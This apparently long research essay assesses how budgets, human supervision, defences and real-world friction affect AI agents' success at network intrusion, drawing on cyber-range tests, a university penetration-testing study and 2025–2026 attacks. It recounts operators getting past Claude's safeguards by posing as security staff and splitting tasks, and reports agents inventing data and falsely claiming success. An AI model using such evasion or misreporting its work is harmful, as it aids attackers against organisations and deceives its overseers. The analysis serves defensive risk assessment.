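The 59% refers to progress through the attack, and no run by these seven models took over the whole company network. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of them, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, and the AI Security Institute later put its average at 16 steps with 100 million. GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million. Raising the budget tenfold, from $8.50 to $85 a run, therefore added about six steps, while 18 months of model progress added about eight. The larger budget gave roughly the same gain as a year of model progress.

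Further steps get expensive quickly, though. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need between two and three more tenfold increases to reach step 32, and a single run would cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even that is probably optimistic, because the later steps seem harder. The researchers estimated at the time that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole network (the institute now says 20), and that the 22 steps completed in the best run would take only about 6 of those 14 hours. That is about 16 minutes for each of those 22 steps and about 48 for each of the last ten.

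Two months after Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, a better model, took over the network with the same 100-million-token limit, so nobody had to spend tens of thousands of dollars to do it.

In another of the institute's tests, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in the hacking suite with the cap of 2.5 million tokens, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved all six every time. The AI Security Institute says recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so tests with a fixed cap understate a new model's ability more than an old one's.

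The industrial range remained unsolved for longer. The most recent of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it either, but it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

### From three runs in ten to every run

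The table gives the institute's results for complete attacks since then.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
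| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If the runs are independent, an attacker needs seven runs with the first version of Mythos Preview, or three with the newer one, for a 90% chance of taking over The Last Ones. Both are versions of the same model, so the April estimate went out of date without a new product. GPT-5.5's equal score also suggests that the jump did not depend on anything peculiar to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics made a similar point, noting that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

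Retries hardly matter any more on Zero Energy. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even at that rate, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. The Astra models also succeeded without using more tokens. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which is less than the token budget with which Opus 4.6 failed on a weaker network.

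The reason GPT-5.6 Sol failed is less clear. According to Thesis9, the institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The network may have been too hard for the model, or the testers may have stopped too soon, and nobody can tell which without running the model for longer.

Extra attempts can still shorten an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, but its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who started twelve copies at once could expect the first to get in after about five hours, and could then stop the rest. At the median run's cost per hour, the twelve copies would cost about $700 in total. A defender would have about ten fewer hours to notice, although twelve intruders would also produce more detectable activity than one.

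#### What Zero Energy left out

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The agents started with a connection to the network but no login. They were told to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account that controls the research division's Windows machines, and were given no further guidance.

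Zorz lists several ways, apart from its size, in which the range was easier than a real network. It had no real users, no buildup of old systems and no security updates from September 2026 onwards. The testers had to switch off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The set-up error, a mistake in the router's settings, let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

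The test was also harder for the agents in some ways than a real attack might be, because they had no internet access, no human to steer them and no specially built software. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing around the end of September with tighter controls on internet access. The controls make the tests safer, but attackers don't face them. An assessor who lowers a Zero Energy score because the test lacked defences should therefore also consider raising it because the agents lacked tools.

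The lack of defenders remains the biggest gap in these tests. In April the institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches individual machines for signs of attack) and real-time incident response, but as of early December 2026 it has published no results from an actively defended network.

### Networks that fight back

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders on simulated networks, but first ran an attacking agent on undefended ones. The agent took all the flags (markers that prove access) on one commercial training network in 77 minutes, and 52% of those on a larger one with 15 machines. On eight networks from an open-source collection, it took 67 of 164 flags and solved all the small and medium-sized networks.

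The researchers then added a defending agent that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. They tried placing one defender at a chokepoint, one on every machine, or one with full control of the whole network. The most effective arrangement reduced the attacker's share of the flags from 100% to zero on networks of 6 and 30 machines. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On a company network, it advanced a third as fast and took 45% fewer machines, or about 6 instead of 11.

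These results suggest that active defence can stop attackers that a long chain of steps cannot. But the attacker had only 60 minutes on the open-source networks, where the defenders finished their initial repairs within about 15. Much of the protection there probably came from fixing weaknesses before the attacker reached them, and an attacker with a larger budget might have found others. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy, so an agent that fails within one hour has used little of the time an attacker could give it. Several of the researchers work for companies with products in this field.

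On the company network, a smaller model acting as the defender noticed the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did and removed malicious software that the leading model had left in place. But it did not change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker ended up with 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Detection lowers a campaign's chance of success only if the defender also takes away the attacker's saved progress.

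The self-inflicted lockout also illustrates Dave Chismon's warning that defensive actions can disrupt the systems they are meant to protect. Companies may be slow to give an AI agent full control of every machine they own, but an assessor who relies on the best results from these experiments assumes that many will.

*BlueSTAR* (2026) tested a less drastic arrangement on live networks of office and industrial machines. Its first layer follows fixed rules and responds quickly to clear signs of an attack. In the second layer, a language model connects weaker signs across machines and over time. The second layer was able to contain attacks that the fixed rules could not, without interfering with the first layer's handling of the rest. Success against Zero Energy's automated protection is therefore poor evidence of how an attacker would fare on networks where the defense also reasons about what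 the intruder is trying to do.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders both benefit from the same progress. They cite hacking contests in which agents attacked and defended simultaneously, with no statistically significant difference between the two sides. If this carries over to real networks, stronger agents will not necessarily make more attacks succeed. But it can carry over only to organisations that use defenders of similar quality, and criminals can look for organisations that don't.

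### Agents on a live university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran an experiment with some of the friction that simulations lack. They used the computer science networks of a large research university, where real people were using about 8,000 machines, including Unix systems, a few Windows machines and internet-connected devices. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. They gave the same job to six existing agents and to their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands work to helper agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The scoring rewarded serious flaws and technically difficult attacks.

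Two versions of ARTEMIS took part. The one supervised by a mixture of models came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The version that used only GPT-5 beat half of the professionals, but only about 6 of its 11 findings were valid. Most of the professionals submitted no invalid findings.

The existing agents did much worse, mostly for reasons a larger budget would not have fixed. Two refused the task, and a third got stuck at an early stage because it followed a rigid plan. OpenAI's Codex decided it had finished in under 20 minutes, and another agent, CyAgent, stopped in just under two hours. More computing power doesn't help an attacker if the agent doesn't use it, so the surrounding software has to keep the agent working.

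The ARTEMIS scaffold made little difference to GPT-5's scores on a standard set of hacking exercises. The model solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, it scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Testing GPT-5 with both scaffolds on the exercises alone would not have revealed this nearly threefold difference. The assumption that exercise results transfer to the field failed here for reasons that have little to do with friction itself, and applying the same discount to every score would not have corrected the error.

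Obstacles on the real network also affected people and agents differently, depending on their tools. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that required them to work through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some minor problems on the same system and moved on. The professionals all gave up on an old server when their modern browsers refused to open it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

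Lin and colleagues also tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws it had missed. They ran it for up to two hours at a time, with hints that ranged from detailed to only the machine's name. It found each flaw at least once. They concluded that it could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to try them. With the vaguest hints, it often submitted a minor flaw on the right machine and then stopped looking. A human who told an agent like this where to look would probably help it more than extra attempts would.

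The experiment left out an important obstacle, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. A real intruder would have failed in some of those attempts and might have lost access. The sample was also too small for statistical tests, and the models are now more than a year old. The study is good evidence that test scores can overstate or understate performance in the field, but it can't show how much detection would have reduced the agents' success.

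*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study from June 2026, describes how the Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring the use of frontier models to defend public bodies. The AI Security Institute also used models to test its own cloud computing systems and found settings that left them less secure than they should have been. Methods that took more human effort, either to build an automated test or to work alongside the model, gave more conclusive results. In The Last Ones, by contrast, an operator with no particular skill could make more progress by paying for more tokens.

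### Why cheap checking matters

The difference probably depends largely on how easy it is to tell whether an attempt has worked. On a cyber range, the agent either has the administrator's password hash or doesn't, but on a real cloud system somebody has to find out whether a suspicious setting is a serious weakness, harmless, or deliberate.

If an agent solves a problem on 5% of its attempts and an attacker runs it 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 99.4%. If a free and perfect check can pick out the right answer, the 95% failure rate hardly matters. If the attacker has no check and has to choose one answer blindly, the chance of being right is still 5%. If the check accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

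The university experiment gives an idea of how much checking can add to an agent's cost. ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run with GPT-5. The version with several models cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Over the ten hours that counted towards the score, the first version cost about $182, or $30 per valid finding, and the second about $590, or $66 per valid finding. Suppose a professional needs an hour, at $60, to check each submission. Each version made 11 submissions, so under this assumption checking adds $660 to both bills, and both then cost about $140 per valid finding. The cheaper agent loses its advantage because the attacker has to pay a person to sort through its mistakes. Whether an unreliable agent is worth using for a given purpose therefore depends partly on how much it costs to check its work.

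Agents can't always check their own results. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server's reply contained a code that normally means success. The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately. The triage module is meant to catch such errors, but it missed some. Lin and colleagues expect that better use of graphical interfaces will prevent many of these errors.

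A reliable check of success lets an attacker improve the agent itself as well as rerun it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, by Wei and colleagues, examined what an adversary could gain from a modest, fixed computing budget. According to a summary by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the adversary could raise an agent's capability by more than 40%. A test of the agent as its developer supplied it would miss this improvement. An assessor who tests an agent once and then lowers the result to allow for friction may therefore be adjusting it in the wrong direction, at least for tasks where success is easy to verify.

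Wei and colleagues distinguish environments that keep their state after an attempt from those that don't. If a practice exercise resets itself, the attacker can make any number of identical attempts and keep the one that worked. In an environment that keeps its state, a failed attempt changes the conditions for the next one. This can help the attacker, as in the case RAND described, where one model continued from the progress another had left. It can also hurt, because a crashed service stays down and an alarm stays raised. Most cyber ranges reset between runs and have nobody to notice alarms, so successes counted over separate runs come from easier conditions than many real targets offer.

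Checking is especially easy when an agent searches for flaws in software that the attacker can run privately, because the agent can test each suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the model can also turn previously unknown flaws (zero-days) into working attacks. These discoveries would be just as dangerous if only a small fraction of the model's attempts had succeeded.

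Newer models also need fewer attempts to succeed. On FrontierCyber, a test suite that uses real software and devices as targets, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra discovered and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely deployed software and in mobile systems. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token for both models. Obstacles on a target's network don't slow the work of finding zero-days and developing exploits for them.

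On a live system, by contrast, a single wrong action can end the attempt. Lin and colleagues had to plan for scans heavy enough to disrupt services, exploits that damage data, and repeated login attempts that lock accounts. They forbade such actions to protect the university's users, but an intruder also has reason to avoid them, since each one draws attention or destroys the access it needs.

A real campaign usually combines steps the attacker can rehearse on a private copy with steps that must be done on the live system, and the mix greatly affects the odds of success. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and any failure on the live system ends the attempt. If all ten steps happen on the live system, the attack succeeds 11% of the time. If the attacker can perfect seven of them beforehand on a private copy, only three can still fail, and the attack succeeds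 51% of the time. This assumes the copy matches the target. If the target has an unusual configuration, some of the rehearsed steps may fail, and the attacker will learn this only on the live system.

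## How much human supervision repairs

A person supervising an agent can fix failures that more attempts and computing power don't. The fix may be as simple as restarting a frozen run. The person can also choose targets the agent has a chance against, discard its false claims of success, or supply a step it can't find by itself.

The hint trials on the university network give a rough idea of how much it helps when a person supplies a missing step. When Lin and colleagues pointed ARTEMIS towards flaws it had missed, it found them in 7 of 12 trials with the three most detailed levels of hint and in 1 of 8 with the two vaguest. These are few trials, and the people who wrote the hints already knew where the flaws were, which an attacker's supervisor would have to work out.

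### Why a few corrections can be worth so much

An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the 32-step chain 3% of the time on its own. If a supervisor notices every failure and has time to complete one failed step by hand, the agent finishes 16% of the time. With up to three corrections it finishes 60% of the time, and with up to five, 91%. Even when it needs all five corrections, the agent does 27 of the 32 steps itself.

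The gain shrinks quickly if the supervisor misses errors. Suppose the supervisor can make unlimited corrections but notices only some failures, and each unnoticed failure ruins the attempt. A supervisor who notices 90% of failures raises the agent's success rate from 3% to 72%. One who notices 50% raises it to 19%, and one who notices 20% raises it to 7%.

A supervisor who believed the agent's reports would notice roughly one in five errors. Lia and Dipta found that, in runs without planted hazards, agents claimed success in 81% of their failures, though the study counted whole runs rather than single steps. A poor supervisor can also spoil good work. If the supervisor catches half of the errors but wrongly overrules one correct step in 20, the agent finishes only 4% of the time, hardly better than working alone.

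### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack in which people supervised AI agents. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified victims. The operators got around Claude's safeguards by posing as staff of legitimate security firms and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless individually.

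Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They approved the move from scouting to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take.

These interventions were short. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours taking and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Human time was about 3% to 5% of the total in these examples. Anthropic attributes 10% to 20% of total effort to people overall, so the operators presumably did a good deal of work outside such reviews.

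Some of the human work came before the attacks began. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework that ran Claude and that this was the hardest part. Klein thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also kept records of everything it found, so the operators could resume after an interruption without reconstructing its progress.

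The supervisors were needed partly because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. At least one attack run without people has been reported since.

Outsiders doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same group has attacked them. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Beaumont also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and existing tools could detect them. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt".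 Anthropic also had to correct its summary, which first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says thousands of requests, often several per second.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders don't know how often people had to intervene or where Claude went wrong. This is the most serious gap for measuring what supervision repairs. Claude and its supervisors together succeeded in a handful of about 30 attempts, and there is no record of what Claude would have managed alone. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's false reports of success may explain why so few of the intrusions worked. If so, the operators' checks came too late or missed a lot.

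The campaign may also have been unusual. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American company's model when that company could monitor its use, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. A group that wanted to stay hidden might supervise its agents much more closely.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* takes the campaign as evidence that people and models divided the work. The models of late 2025 were good at individual technical steps, but they struggled to hold a strategy over thousands of interactions, keep track of a network's state, and abandon an approach that wasn't working, so people handled these parts. Irregular warned against treating the models' limits as stable, and a year later GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy without human guidance. That network had no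 defenders, but at least on targets like it, an agent needs much less from its supervisor than it did in 2025.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

The espionage case can't show how results change with the amount of human effort. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* offers a small comparison. Over two weeks, staff used several leading models to look for insecure settings in a separate copy of the institute's research platform, assuming an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access. They tried three methods:

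- A commercial coding agent read the source code and reported weaknesses. This took the least human effort to start.
- An agent ran by itself inside the copy, in a test that staff had built, and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- A security researcher worked with the model, approved each action before it ran, and followed the best leads by hand.

Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already handled elsewhere in the code. Only the institute's most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time, although it was the easiest to start.

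The other two methods both found a flaw that let an ordinary user access other people's data. Exploiting it took a chain of five steps, which the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. One model found the chain for less than £150 in usage fees, and the whole project cost under £1,000 in fees, not counting staff time.

The agent that ran by itself found the same flaw as the one with a researcher approving each action. People had contributed earlier by building a test with a clear goal. An unreliable agent may therefore need no supervision during a run if someone can define success precisely enough for a machine to check. An outside attacker would be worse placed than AISI to sort through the noisy reports, because the engineers who did the sorting knew the system.

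The institute's better monitoring system detected some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. A basic commercial alarm detected none of the autonomous agent's activity. On a live target, a supervisor could hold back the actions most likely to be detected. For an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts, cutting the share of failures that defenders catch from 5% to 1% would raise the campaign's chance of success from 51% to 84%.

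### Counting the help an agent needs

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team that tested the Gemini 1.0 models, tried to measure human help in bits. An expert went down a ranked list of the agent's proposed actions and picked one that made progress. Picking action number i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first action counted as 1 bit, the third as about 3.6 and the tenth as about 6.8. The bits add up over the task, so an agent that is closer to completing it alone should need fewer.

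The formula assumes that the expert chooses action i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1 over an infinite list. The team then used the total number of bits to estimate the agent's chance of finishing alone, which halves with each bit.

Højmark and colleagues found these estimates far too low and explained the error with the theory of sampling rare events. The correct factor for each step is the chance that the model takes an action by itself, divided by the chance that the expert's procedure selects it. The formula instead uses a number that depends only on the action's place in the list. The researchers judged the estimates unreliable for decisions about safety.

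The number of bits has a different weakness as a measure of supervision: it leaves out how hard the choice was. Picking the fourth action takes 4.3 bits whether a bystander or only a specialist could see that it was right. Later researchers have mostly measured what models do unaided separately from what people can do with them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues credit the 2024 team but build their guarantees on unaided attempts at each step, while other researchers give real people a model and see how far they get.

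Still, the method illustrates how much better an agent can perform with supervision. Suppose that at each of ten steps an agent proposes three equally likely actions, one of which works. Alone, it finishes about once in 59,000 runs, but with an expert who always recognises the right action, it finishes every time. The expert has to read 30 proposals and recognise the right one at all ten steps.

### The supervisor's skill

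How much of this gain real supervisors achieve depends on their expertise, and sometimes they do worse than the agent would alone. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 newly written challenges, and analysed 2,299 messages. As time pressure grew, many teams handed whole tasks to the assistant. Experts gave it detailed technical context and did better. Novices wrote vague prompts that led to errors, and some kept asking for new answers in the hope that one would work.

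The researchers ran four agent systems on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points for $96.32 in usage fees, enough for second place overall. Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the bottleneck, and recommend that agents run on their own while people occasionally steer them and check results.

Skill in this contest also included both hacking knowledge and experience using AI. Participants who knew little about hacking but had often used AI on security problems achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were small, and the participants rated their own expertise.

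Accounts of another contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, conflict. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams supervising AI agents solved challenges at a higher rate than human-only teams, with the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell's (2026) *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reports that output rose as much as 4.1 times among elite teams and that less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Different measures may partly explain the conflict, since a team can solve a larger share of its challenges without getting through many more.

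Two RAND studies suggest that supervisors need much less skill than they did in 2025. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to 2025 models. Most gains were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

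RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people only had to work around hung processes. In the first study, people had struggled to do the work themselves with a chatbot's advice, while in the second they watched an agent do it.

These challenges had clear answers and no defenders, so a supervisor hardly needed to recognise errors. Where success is harder to check, a novice is still at a disadvantage. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes non-experts handing over planning and troubleshooting to models, while experts mainly use models to work faster. The people who hand over the most are also the least able to tell when a plan has gone wrong. Novices doing laboratory work with a model's guidance have the same problem.

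An agent's score when working alone is therefore not an upper limit on what it can do under supervision. Good advice can also break the transfer assumption behind the guarantees that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive from failed test runs. The agent with an 8.8% chance at each of four steps had less than a 1% chance of finishing within ten attempts in total. If a supervisor's advice raises its chance at each step to 50%, it finishes within ten attempts 83% of the time.

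### What supervision costs an attacker

An attacker has to find a skilled supervisor and pay for their time, which limits the number of targets. Suppose each target needs five decisions of ten minutes each. One operator can cover the 30 targets of an espionage campaign in 25 hours, but 1,000 companies would take about 104 eight-hour days. A spy can easily put in 25 hours, but a criminal gang trying to extort thousands of victims would have to hire more people or let the agents run alone.

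Because of these costs, supervision makes up for poor reliability least in the mass attacks that OpenAI's High threshold is about, and most when a well-staffed group goes after a few valuable targets. A model that needed a person to correct it five times during an attack wouldn't meet one route to the Critical threshold, which requires a model to attack from start to finish by itself, but a government's hackers might get the same result with it.

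Waiting for human approval also gives defenders time. CyberScoop reports that the operators in the 2025 campaign worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off. An agent that asked for approval as they left on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours for an answer. To avoid the delay, a group would need supervisors working in shifts or an agent it trusted to continue without approval.

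## What attacks on real organisations in 2025 and 2026 show

The hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign still approved each major step. In November 2026, Google's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a cyberattack that its analysts believe is the first run by AI from start to finish.

Real attacks are in one way better evidence about friction than any cyber range, because real organisations have odd configurations, forgotten machines and sometimes a security team on duty. But they are worse in that nobody knows how many of them failed, whereas testers know how many of their own runs did.

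### An attack with nobody at the controls

Google's analysts found the system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operators had left exposed. It links several AI agents, some running on leading commercial models (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). When the maker of a widely used program publishes a patch, the agents compare the old code with the new, infer which flaw the patch fixes, write an exploit and run it without needing anyone's approval. The operators left comments in Russian, and victims' data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

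It isn't clear how well the system worked. Matthews (2026) notes in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says that the attackers automated everything up to gaining access, while Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, refers only to an "attempted break-in". The stolen data supports Vanderlee's account, but the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from older kinds of attack.

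When the International AI Safety Report came out in February, friction still seemed to rule out a complete attack without human help. It evidently no longer does, but one confirmed case is not enough to estimate the success rate. Google also said that some of the AI-written exploits failed and that the tools often leave recognisable traces. Otto describes this as trading stealth for speed.

### Hundreds of exploits that didn't work

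The clearest example of mass failure began on 21 October, when developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Otto reports that hundreds of purported exploits for them appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

A failure rate of 90% or 95% among exploits doesn't protect websites that haven't installed the patch, because anyone who gets hold of one working exploit can use it against all of them. If 300 exploits appear and 95% are useless, 15 still work. The 285 failures may even help attackers a little, since defenders have to work out which of the 300 are real.

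The episode is weaker evidence about attacks than it first appears, for both sides of the debate. Nobody has reported how many of these exploits were used against real targets, and some of their creators may have cared more about getting attention than about attacking anyone.

Some attackers also run AI at someone else's expense, so even a tiny success rate is profitable. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services, and others breaking into companies' cloud accounts to run AI there. According to Matthews, some of these companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and in the worst cases the total reached $1 million. At the Zero Energy price of $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts.

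Speed also makes up for failure. As Costello told Information Age, a patch protects an organisation only once it is installed. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install patches, and an attacking agent makes one attempt a day, each with an independent 5% chance of success. If the agent takes 20 days to write a working exploit, 10 days remain and the chance of a break-in is 40%. If it takes 3 days, 27 days remain and the chance is 75%, even though the agent is no more reliable.

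Attacks now take less time to prepare. ITPro describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

### Who gets hit

Some of the best evidence about friction comes from an attacker who kept notes. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, with low to medium technical skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, about 15 a day, in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic in and out of a network. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks, and got in through login pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords.

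Beyond that, the attacker "largely failed". The notes record that attacks repeatedly failed because organisations had already patched the flaw, closed the connection the attack needed, or were running a version that the flaw didn't affect. When an organisation had good security, the attacker moved on to another. Even at one organisation the attacker had broken into, the most important systems were "well-protected", according to the notes.

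As its defenders would expect, friction determined which organisations the attacker got into, and how far, but there were still hundreds of victims. The number of organisations is smaller than 600 because some of them owned several of the firewalls. An assessor could use this case to argue that a well-run bank had little to fear from an amateur with AI in early 2026, but not that few people would suffer if amateurs had it.

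Whether better security reduces the total number of victims or only changes who they are depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose 600 of 10,000 companies are easy to break into, and a gang has time to exploit 50 of them. If 300 of the 600 improve their security, the gang still finds 50 victims. If the gang had agents that could handle thousands of break-ins, it would hit all 600, and the same improvements would save 300 companies. Better agents therefore make each unprotected company more likely to become a victim, but they also make each security improvement do more to reduce the total number of victims. Attackers may already be competing for the same easy victims, since one of the scripts on the exploit_agent server removed tools that rival intruders had left behind. This is weak evidence, because hackers were throwing each other off machines long before AI.

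Agents can also find easy victims themselves. In August 2026, attackers compromised customers' installations of PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers. According to Information Age, they used language models to test known flaws and compile lists of targets in a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

Some of the problems that stopped the amateur attacker in the AWS case in February would probably not stop the same attacker now. The attacker couldn't repair an exploit that failed or improvise when the real network differed from the AI's plan, and newer tools do much of that work themselves. By November, Vanderlee was describing agents that explore several routes and "troubleshoot errors" on their own.

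Attackers do not always keep to small and careless targets. Google saw attackers use one of the freely available hacking frameworks against an American aerospace organisation, but did not say whether they got in. Martin writes that another framework, ARTEX, was reportedly behind an October incident that compromised the European Commission.

### Four break-ins in five attacks

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents. The agency wrote in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* that the attackers had compromised their victims in every case it knew of. The victims included operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland means suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecoms, among others.

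Two days later the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF slightly different figures. Constantin (2026) reports in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that four of five confirmed attacks succeeded. Three of the five were on critical-infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. None caused a major outage. SRF did not explain why the count had changed from every attack succeeding to four in five.

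The agents tried default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws in systems connected to the internet. When a defence blocked them, they switched to another known method, which can greatly increase the chance of getting in. Suppose there are ten common weaknesses, and a company has dealt with each one with 95% probability, independently of the others. An attacker who tries a single method gets in 5% of the time. An agent that tries all ten gets in 40% of the time, although each method still fails 95% of the time. If the probability that the company has dealt with each weakness is 99%, the figures are 1% and about 10%.

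This also explains why attackers can still do well even if the British agency is right about defence. According to Martin, the agency said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But a company that follows that practice in nine places out of ten leaves the tenth open to the agent. The Swiss agency therefore wants extra login checks "consistently and without exception" and critical patches on exposed systems within 24 hours.

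The British statement is about what victims could have done, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to worry less about AI agents. An assessor who wants to discount a test score has to know what organisations actually do, and the British agency itself says many have tolerated their weaknesses for years.

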